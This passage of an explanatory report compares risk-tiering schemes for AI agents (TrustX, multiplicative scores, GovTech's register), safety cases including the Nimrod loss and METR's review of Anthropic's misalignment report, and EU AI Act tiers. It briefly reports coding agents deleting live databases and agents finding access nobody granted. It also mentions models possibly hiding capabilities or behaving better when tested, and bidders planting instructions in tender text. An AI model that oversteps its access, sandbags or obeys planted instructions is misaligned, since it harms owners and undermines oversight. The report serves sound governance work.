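(11 × 1 + 3) / 12 = 14 / 12 ≈ 1.17

TrustX separates low from medium risk at 1.5, so the average alone would make this agent low risk. An agent with 1s elsewhere would need three 3s to reach 1.5. Ten 1s and two 2s also average 1.17, so the average can't show whether an agent has one severe problem or two moderate ones. One of TrustX's examples is an agent that uses regulated data, such as medical records, to advise people. It averages 1.42, but its 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier.

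Under the developers' published rules, the average never helps to separate low from medium risk, though they say they kept it for that purpose. Any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one 2 or 3, which already takes it out of the low tier.

The maximum rule has the opposite fault of putting too many agents in the higher tiers. TrustX's developers scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, and four came out as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject came out as medium risk. Adding dimensions makes the problem worse. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, an agent would have a 27% chance of landing in the top tier with three dimensions and a 72% chance with twelve. Real dimensions overlap, so the true difference is probably smaller.

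TrustX's developers acknowledge that critics may find the rule too restrictive, but reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings lead to better products in the long run. This is a good argument for flagging every 3, but a weaker one for giving every agent with a 3 the same heavy controls, since an agent that reads medical records and one that answers the public pose different problems.

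### Scoring the shop agent with TrustX

The scores below assume that the shop has already limited the agent to one order at a time and set it to start a new session for each email.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | Nobody reviews ordinary replies or small refunds as they happen. |
| Decision scope | 1 | Each decision concerns one customer's request. |
| Temporal coupling (whether errors build up over time) | 1 | The agent handles each email separately. |
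| Action authority | 3 | It issues refunds. |
| System reach | 3 | It uses an outside payment service. |
| Blast radius (how many people a failure can affect) | 3 | It deals with the public. |
| Persistence (memory) | 2 | It sees earlier messages from the same customer. |
| Reversibility | 2 | Staff can correct a refund but can't unsend an email. |
| Control over other agents | 1 | It has none. |
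| Data sensitivity | 2 | Orders and addresses are confidential. |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 1 | It sees only one order. |
| Data egress (ways for data to leave) | 2 | It sends replies and refund requests through restricted channels. |

The scores total 24 and average 2, which would make the agent medium risk. Under the maximum rule it is high risk, because four of its scores are high. The shop could lower some of these scores, for example by having staff approve every refund, but the agent would stay high risk as long as its replies went to the public.

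For high-risk agents, TrustX recommends controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and suggests that the board may need to approve deployment. A shop with five staff probably has no board, and an outside validator's fee would be hard to justify for 50-euro refunds once a daily cap limits the total. The medium-risk controls, which include an off-switch, limits on behaviour and closer monitoring, would suit the shop better. The scores of 3 are still useful for deciding what to fix. The 3 for action authority is a reason to set the daily cap, and the 3 for blast radius is a reason to check replies every week.

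The result also depends on who does the scoring. TrustX's table reserves an action authority score of 3 for agents that can carry out transactions in full, but its example of an agent that makes payments scores only 1. The table also gives anything public-facing a 3 for blast radius, but an example covering customer-facing question-and-answer agents scores 1. An assessor who scored the shop agent as leniently as TrustX's payment agent would call it medium risk.

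The developers acknowledge that scoring is subjective and describe their example scores as illustrative. They don't report testing whether different assessors agree, or whether agents in the top tier cause more harm than others. In the experiments on threat analysis, researchers disagreed with most of the ratings that one company's STRIDE team gave its threats, which gives some reason for concern.

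### Multiplying impact by autonomy

An error that could do great harm matters less if a person is likely to stop it, and multiplication is one way to express this. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a score for agents at financial institutions:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points if it only reads internal data to 5 points if it makes irreversible changes. The tool score is capped at 20, so the highest possible risk score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, those below 15.2 are in the lowest, and the rest are in the middle.

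The cap stops a long list of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. One of the paper's invented agents has 60 tools that can only read documents. Simply adding its tool points to the product of impact and autonomy would give a score of 32, but the capped formula gives 9.2.

The shop agent fits level 4 on this autonomy scale, where people see exceptions but not routine actions. Two of its tools read internal data, and two others send mail and issue refunds, which the shop may be unable to reverse. These four tools give it a tool score of 11. If the shop rates the impact as 4, the agent scores 0.6 × (4 × 4) + 0.4 × 11 = 14, in the lowest tier. An impact of 5 gives 16.4, in the middle tier. The maximum impact of 10 gives 28.4, just short of the top tier.

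A small change in one rating can thus move the agent to another tier, and the impact scale is little help to a shop choosing that rating. The scale was designed for banks, and a 10 stands for uses such as unchecked access to a trading system. A loss that is minor for a large bank could bankrupt the shop.

Multiplying impact by autonomy can also hide a severe hazard. An agent with an impact of 9 that needs approval for every action (autonomy 1) scores at most 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, so it is always in the lowest tier. That is reasonable only if the approvers catch dangerous actions, and few developers did in Anthropic's test of its coding agent. A bank that used the tier to decide how carefully to test such an agent would test it lightly and rely almost entirely on the approvers.

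Narayanan and Nagaraj tried the formula on 17 simulated agents. The test shows that the arithmetic works as they intended, but not that agents with higher scores do more damage in practice.

### Rating each risk separately

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework starts from an agent's capabilities, meaning the kinds of action it can take on its own, rather than giving the whole agent one score. A draft register links each capability to specific risks and suggests controls for them. The framework also covers risks from the agent's parts, such as its model and memory, and from how the system is put together.

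The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each rating. Only risks that reach both minimums need explicit controls. In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 possible risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten remain, and the register links these to 17 controls. In a second example, an agent that builds web apps has 48 possible risks. The company is more cautious and sets the minimum likelihood at 3, so 25 remain.

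Two of the framework's capabilities fit the shop agent closely. It sends official communications, which risks inaccurate promises, and carries out business transactions, which risks unauthorised payments. The shop might rate inaccurate promises 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so they would need controls under the minimums from the web research example. The register's suggestions include fixed templates for standard messages and human approval for sensitive ones. A single refund above 50 euros might rate 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, because the payment service rejects it.

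This method takes account of the safeguards the shop already has, whereas TrustX puts the agent in its top tier because it deals with the public, whatever else the shop does. The shop must remember that the low rating for refund risk depends on the payment service's limit, and would be wrong if somebody raised or removed that limit.

Requiring both minimums also exempts seemingly unlikely disasters from explicit controls. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would not need one, while a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. A team can fix this by also requiring a control for any risk with an impact of 5. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

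### Tiers for the shop agent's actions

The shop agent is high risk under a maximum rule, medium under an average, and low or medium under multiplication. No evidence shows which result best predicts harm. The shop can avoid much of this problem by asking Dayos's three questions about each action, because it can then treat dangerous actions strictly without slowing down harmless ones.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Can staff review each one? | Treatment |
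|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order or the returns policy | Usually small | It can send a correction. | No, there are too many. | Automatic, with a weekly check of a sample |
| Refund up to 50 euros under fixed rules | Small, if a daily cap applies | Sometimes | Only with a lot of work | Automatic, up to the cap |
| Issue any other refund | Moderate | Sometimes | Yes, there are few. | Staff approve |
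| Change the email address on an order | Possibly serious | It can restore the address but can't take back disclosed details. | Yes, there are few. | Closed to the agent |
| Change its own limits or access | Serious | Not reliably | Yes, there are few. | Closed to the agent |

The email address on an order protects the customer's details much as a password would, because the redesigned agent sends replies only to that address. Anyone who could change it could receive those details. The agent can't currently edit orders, but staff might later add that ability to save time, and a risk list based only on payment size would not show the danger.

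IMDA's guidance is stricter about replies. It lists sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. Staff would soon become careless if they had to approve every message, so it makes more sense to require approval only for replies that promise something outside the returns policy or concern an injury.

Sorting actions takes more work than scoring the agent once. The five actions in the table need 15 judgments, and every new tool adds more. Software also has to enforce the tiers.

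Rating each action separately can also miss a dangerous sequence. Each reset in the Clorox case might have looked routine on its own. The shop agent could approve ten 40-euro refunds for one customer without breaking the 50-euro limit. The software should therefore limit the number of refunds per customer and send further requests to staff.

A fixed tier may also be wrong in unusual circumstances. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, deals with this. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but has to ask before it edits them or runs commands. A user can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. The shop could similarly send an otherwise routine refund to staff when the customer's email address is new or the order has already had a refund.

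## Written safety arguments for a tender-evaluation system and the Nimrod aircraft

A safety case explains in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, which a risk tier doesn't do because it only sets how carefully staff treat an action. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and new British systems in sectors such as defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before approval (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*, 2021). A small team can write one in an afternoon, but if nobody checks it, it may make the team feel safer without reducing the risk.

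### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents a template with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shop agent cannot refund more than 50 euros at a time". Evidence consists of facts that people can check, such as a test in which the payment service rejected a refund of 51 euros. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case that the payment service is the agent's only route to the shop's money.

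The argument is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. If the agent also had a login for the shop's bank, the 51-euro test would give the same result, but the claim would be false.

Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses in the studies they reviewed. Many safety cases compared a system with an older one without saying how safe the older one was or how much worse the new one could be. Many set no standard for the evidence, such as how recent it had to be. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. The template therefore requires each safety case to state its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the events after which a new check is needed.

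### One claim about tender evaluation

Lee and colleagues tried the template on a pilot system that evaluates tenders, the bids companies submit for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of the two reviewers. It receives the bid and the scoring rules, and writes an assessment with reasons. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with human reviewers just by copying them.

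Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that the process with AI is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the process with two people. The new process counts as no worse if a person and the AI disagree no more often than two people do, and if their inconsistency stays below 5%. Across 200 invented tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

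The numbers support only the weaker conclusion that the two processes look about equally consistent. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200, which is too small to show that the AI process is better. The paper is also unclear about what has to stay below 5%, because it gives the tested difference as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. If the limit applies to the gap between the processes rather than to the AI process's own inconsistency, that inconsistency could reach almost 8% and still pass.

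Lee and colleagues do not list findings that would defeat the claim, but their description suggests several. One is that the two reviewers agree but are both wrong. If the AI and the person both favoured long, polished bids, their scores would match and the better supplier might lose. The government has a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but one who copied the first would catch none of them and still have an inconsistency of zero.

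Another is that the person stops judging independently. In the trial, the person and the AI scored each tender separately, but in use the AI's assessments assist the human reviewer, who may read them first and go along with them. The two would then agree more often even though the reviewer was checking less carefully.

Bidders could also undermine the claim by planting instructions in their bids, since they write the text that the AI reads and profit from a high score. The evidence that Lee and colleagues list for the pilot includes no test with such a bid. The researchers measured fairness, but their argument gives figures only for consistency.

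The pilot's safety case is vague about updates too. Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of agreement and fairness but do not name the events that should prompt a new evaluation. Obvious candidates are a new version of the model, a change to the scoring rules, inconsistency above 5% and the discovery of a bid with hidden instructions. A new model version matters most for a small team, because the supplier can change the model without asking. The government could keep the 200 tenders and run them through the system again after each change.

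### Gross disproportion in British safety law

The template requires a threshold but leaves the user to choose it, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why 5% is acceptable. British safety law has had a general test for acceptable risk since 1949, when the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner had died when an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed, and the Board argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much. The law required the Board to do what was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a court decides this by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the employer has to prove that they are.

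The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, calls risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In its guidance, HSE considers it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to spend the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE has no fixed ratio for the cases in between. In the 1980s, it suggested to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that a precaution could be worth requiring even if it cost up to three times the value of its benefit for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

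This test requires more review than the economic one. Under the economic test, the shop would stop reviewing its agent when another hour of review, at 40 euros, had less than a 2% chance of catching a 2,000-euro fault. If it could stop only when the cost exceeded three times the benefit, it would have to continue until the chance fell below about 0.7%. The British duty protects people's health and safety, so it would not cover refunds or leaked addresses. But the extra caution still makes sense when the shop decides on precautions and its customers bear most of the harm.

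### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws behind the fire in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

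The Nimrod had a safety case that should have exposed those flaws. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced it between 2001 and 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The document listed the fatal hazard as number H73, but BAE Systems had not properly assessed it. The company left 40% of all the hazards marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable".

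Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people producing the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. But the record was weaker evidence by 2005, because the aircraft and its use had changed. Its permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated from about 1989, and the air force had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave describes this as a warning that people should have heeded.

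The people most likely to know where the Nimrods leaked were the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that they had no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave thought that the document's length was part of a wider problem. He criticised military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and said that consultants sometimes wrote long documents to justify their invoices. A reader with a few hours could easily miss one hazard among so many. But people who assumed that the aircraft was safe might have left H73 out of a one-page safety case altogether. The Nimrod example therefore shows that a long document can come with very little scrutiny. It doesn't show that short documents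 get more, because the review had no short safety case for comparison.

The student experiments at Leuven support this, since teams that spent longer on their analysis did not find more valid threats. The number of unresolved serious hazards is a better measure than pages or hours. Anyone who had checked this for the Nimrod before the handover would have found that 40% of the hazards were still open.

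Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He wanted the people who operate a system to help write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because they should argue that people have the risks under control, not that the system is safe.

The review also shows how hard it is to judge which risks are tolerable. Haddon-Cave thought the Ministry's team had rated the fire hazard far too leniently. The coroner who investigated the deaths, by contrast, recommended grounding the whole fleet until the air force had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave attributed this recommendation to a misunderstanding of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

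### Leveson's objection and the replies

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe may stem from a deeper problem with safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that trying to make this argument invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

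The bias may also spread to the people who check the work. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as saying that regulators adopt the mindset of those who present the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod reports without reading them, which is a simpler failing, but its approval also fits this description.

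Advocates of safety cases reply that other methods have the same weakness. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. Another contributor to the mailing list agreed that the bias was real but thought it affected every form of regulation. That contributor had worked on a rail project with 50 people over three years and found the safety case helped the team keep track of hazards as staff came and went.

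Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases at the University of York, accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They admit that almost no research tests whether safety cases make systems safer. The main study of the question relied on earlier literature and interviews. Most other safety activities have no better evidence behind them, so Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on something else, though nobody has the data to answer that yet.

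In his speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but he largely shared Leveson's concern, since he also complained that they tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies. Critics sometimes cite the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* states that the accident report named their use as a major contributor to the loss, but it omits Haddon-Cave's support for using them properly.

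A team can reduce the bias by giving one person the job of proving the safety case wrong. In the shop, somebody who did not set up the agent could spend an hour trying to disprove each claim, for example by using a private email address to ask for another customer's order. This test doesn't require a specialist, and it produces better evidence than having a second person read the safety case and agree with it. It will still miss attacks that nobody in the shop can imagine.

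### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a very large safety case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, puts it at 186 pages and notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument on this risk has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and so behave better in tests than in real use.

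In October, three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

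The researchers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues thus accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument. The reasons for the conclusion matter because some stop being true sooner than others. Safeguards can still work for a more capable model if they are good enough, whereas limited capability lasts only until such a model arrives. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that another catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for that risk.

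A small team often makes a similar argument, that its agent lacks the access to do serious harm. Lee and colleagues classify such claims separately from claims about a model's own limits. Claims about access are easier to check. The shop's staff can test the agent's credentials directly, and the result doesn't depend on how capable the model is, whereas Anthropic has to infer what a model can't do from tests in which the model may hide its abilities.

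Claims about an agent's access can also be wrong, because an agent may find access that nobody gave it, as Anthropic's models and the PocketOS agent did. The risk is lower for the shop agent because it can't open web pages or run commands, so it has few places to find a password and no tool for using one.

Limiting an agent's access also doesn't prevent harm from the access it needs for its job. The shop agent has to write to customers, so it can mislead them.

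### A one-page safety case for the shop agent

The safety case below assumes that the shop has adopted the changes that limit data theft, replaced the agent's database password with a read-only one, and capped automatic refunds at 300 euros a day. Every Monday, staff check the refund total and read 50 of the previous week's replies.

The main claim is that the shop has the agent's risks under control while the agent answers questions about orders and returns in two languages and issues refunds of up to 50 euros. The claim does not cover product safety questions, which go to staff.

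| Claim | Argument and evidence | What would defeat it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic refunds can cost at most 300 euros a day, or 2,100 euros between weekly checks. | The payment service enforces both limits and is the agent's only route to money. It refused when staff tried to exceed each limit. | A refund above either limit goes through. | Somebody changes the limits or the payment account. |
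| 2. The agent can't reveal one customer's details to another. | Software gives the model one order and sends the reply only to the address on that order. Staff asked for test orders from other addresses and received no details. | A test email obtains details from somebody else's order. | The agent gets a new tool or data source, or gains the power to edit orders. |
| 3. The agent can't change or delete orders. | Its database password only permits reading. The database refused when staff tried to delete an invented order. | The database accepts a change. | Somebody replaces the password or moves the database. |
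| 4. WEAKEST CLAIM. Seriously wrong replies are rare, and staff find frequent mistakes within a week. | Software inserts the returns policy word for word. Staff read the weekly sample and receive every message that disputes an earlier reply. | The sample contains several wrong promises, or customers report a frequent mistake that staff missed. | The supplier updates the model, the shop changes its policy, or staff miss a Monday check. |

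Two risks remain. A dishonest customer can get an undeserved refund within the limits, and a customer may act on a wrong reply before anybody corrects it. The page should also give the date and name the person who accepted these risks and the person who tried to disprove the claims.

The fourth claim is the weakest because its evidence depends on how the model behaves. In the first three, other software blocks the dangerous action, so one blocked attempt is good evidence for as long as the settings stay the same. For the fourth, staff judge hundreds of replies a week from a sample of 50. They would almost certainly notice a mistake that appeared in one in ten replies but would usually miss one that appeared in one in 500. A sample that size can't support a promise to correct every wrong reply within a week, so the claim is only that staff will find frequent mistakes.

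The person who used to answer the shop's email is well placed to challenge this claim, because they know which questions customers ask and which answers have caused trouble before. Writing the result down also helps whoever takes over the agent later. UK Ministry of Defence guidance gives staff turnover as one reason for keeping written safety cases, and when one person leaves a shop with five staff, it loses a fifth of the people who could remember the analysis. If the staff stop doing the Monday check, the fourth claim loses much of its support, and the agent should go back to drafting replies for a person to send.

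## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act and in Canadian government

A business can choose its own tiers for an agent's actions but not the agent's legal tier. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases most duties on what a system is for. It may therefore impose fewer duties for an agent that can delete a company's live database than for one that only reads CVs. Canada's federal government instead scores each system using a questionnaire about its likely effects.

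### How the EU sorts systems by purpose

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces | Nobody may sell or use the system for them. |
| High-risk | Safety components of certain products, and listed uses in areas such as employment, education and credit | The provider must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, among other duties. |
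| Transparency | Systems that talk to people or generate content | People must be able to find out that they are dealing with AI. |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | The tier adds no duties. |

The ninth prohibition, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The two middle tiers can overlap, because a high-risk system that talks to people must also disclose that it is AI.

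A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Most AI systems in these areas are not high-risk, because only the specific uses listed in the annex count.

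Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to identify that purpose. Advertisements and sales material count along with the instructions for use. A provider that markets a tool for recruitment can't avoid the high-risk tier by forbidding that use in its terms of service. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too.

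The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines will still matter to a small team, since the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to use them as a starting point.

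### Article 6(3) step by step

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk tier if the provider judges that the system does only a minor part of the work.

The first step is to check whether Annex III lists the system's use. If it does not, the exemption in Article 6(3) is irrelevant. The exemption also does not apply to a system that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

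The second step is to check whether the system profiles people, because profiling rules out every exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. A customs system that estimates whether a shipment breaks the rules does not profile people if it evaluates the goods. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling either, because it need not involve a judgment or prediction about them.

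In the third step, the provider checks whether the system's task fits at least one of four exemptions. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
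| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new outcome |
| A task that prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs | Recommending how the officer should decide a particular case |

A system can leave the high-risk tier if its task fits one of the exemptions, even though some risk remains. The provider can't instead argue that the system is harmless. Because the provider doesn't have to estimate how much harm the system could do, this test is much quicker than scoring an agent on twelve dimensions, but the provider still has to judge whether the system materially influences a decision. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that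 protect fundamental rights, among other things.

Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what the system is for, and can only help to show that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. By contrast, several of the scoring schemes that companies use give an agent a lower score if somebody approves its actions.

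A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results. The first might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess all three as a single system because together they influence who gets an interview. The draft is less clear about how broadly this rule applies. One passage could mean that no part of an agentic system qualifies for an exemption, while another applies the rule only when the linked parts serve a high-risk purpose together. The second reading makes more sense, since an agent that only schedules interviews poses little risk however many parts it has.

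Finally, the provider must write the assessment down before the system goes on the market or into use. It must describe the system's purpose and explain why Annex III covers the system, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

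### Three agents under the Act

The tiers lead to surprising results for three agents with very different privileges.

| Agent | What it can do | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop agent | Read orders, email customers and refund up to 50 euros | Transparency duties | Annex III does not list customer service for a shop. |
| Applicant ranker | Read CVs and give a recruiter a ranked list | High-risk | Annex III lists the evaluation of job candidates. |
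| Coding agent with production access | Change software and delete live data | Usually outside the high-risk tier | Annex III does not list software development. |

The shop agent has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. One sentence at the top of each email would be enough. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Act also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it in a form that other software can detect, so the shop should ask its supplier whether the model's output is marked this way.

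Whatever the agent's tier, every business that provides or uses AI must also take measures to help its staff understand it, though the law does not prescribe a level of knowledge. The shop could reasonably start by spending an hour explaining the agent's limits to its staff. None of these duties would stop the agent from promising a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

The applicant ranker has far fewer privileges. Suppose it reads CVs from a folder and produces a ranked list, but can't send email, browse the web or change a file. It would pass the three-question screen for data theft because it can't send anything out. Yet the European Commission gives an almost identical system as an example of high-risk AI, even if recruiters can ignore the ranking.

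None of the exemptions is likely to apply. Ranking involves judging each applicant, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor mere preparation. The recruiter also has not yet finished any work for the system to improve or compare. If the ranker uses applicants' personal data to predict how well they would do the job, it is profiling them, which alone rules out an exemption.

A more limited design could stay out of the high-risk tier. According to the draft, exempt systems include those that schedule interviews, check a lawyer's registration number against an official list, or organise the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A system that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is also exempt, but one that chooses the skills itself is not, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

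The coding agent is the most dangerous of the three to its owner's data. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS were coding agents, but Annex III doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use. A coding agent may still count as high-risk if it works as a safety component in critical infrastructure, for example by adjusting the software that controls pressure in a gas network. It may also count as high-risk if the supplier markets it as a general assistant and doesn't rule out uses such as recruitment.

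The shop could move its agent into the high-risk tier without giving it any new privileges. Job applications probably arrive in the same mailbox as customer complaints. If somebody instructed the agent to pick the three best applicants, the shop would have given it a high-risk purpose and could take on a provider's duties. By contrast, raising the refund limit from 50 euros to 5,000 would leave the agent's tier unchanged.

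There are good reasons to base legal duties on a system's purpose. A rejected job applicant usually can't see the ranking, doesn't know what the system got wrong and had no say in whether the employer used it. By contrast, the owner of a coding agent chooses the agent and can restrict its access. An outsider can also establish a system's purpose more easily than its privileges, which can change whenever somebody issues a new password. But a coding agent can harm people other than its owner, as it did the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS. Other laws and contracts may cover that harm, but the AI Act's high-risk duties generally do not.

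A small team therefore can't use the legal tier to decide how much technical analysis an agent needs. A team that stopped after classifying the coding agent as "not high-risk" might never check whether the agent's login can delete live data.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended these rules before most of the high-risk duties took effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) was signed on 8 July and has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

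One reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies can plan for December 2027 but have no guarantee that every standard will be ready by then.

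If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the system is also exempt until its design changes significantly. An applicant ranker launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, although systems intended for public authorities must do so by August 2030. This rule suits a machine with a stable design better than an agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change. A cautious team would assume that it could, because the model determines how the system ranks people.

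The Commission's original Omnibus proposal, in November 2025, would have removed the duty to register systems exempt under Article 6(3). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union kept the duty, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and shortened the form. Neither Cuatrecasas nor Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by another law firm, mentions registration among the main changes, so a reader who had followed the proposal might wrongly conclude that the duty no longer exists.

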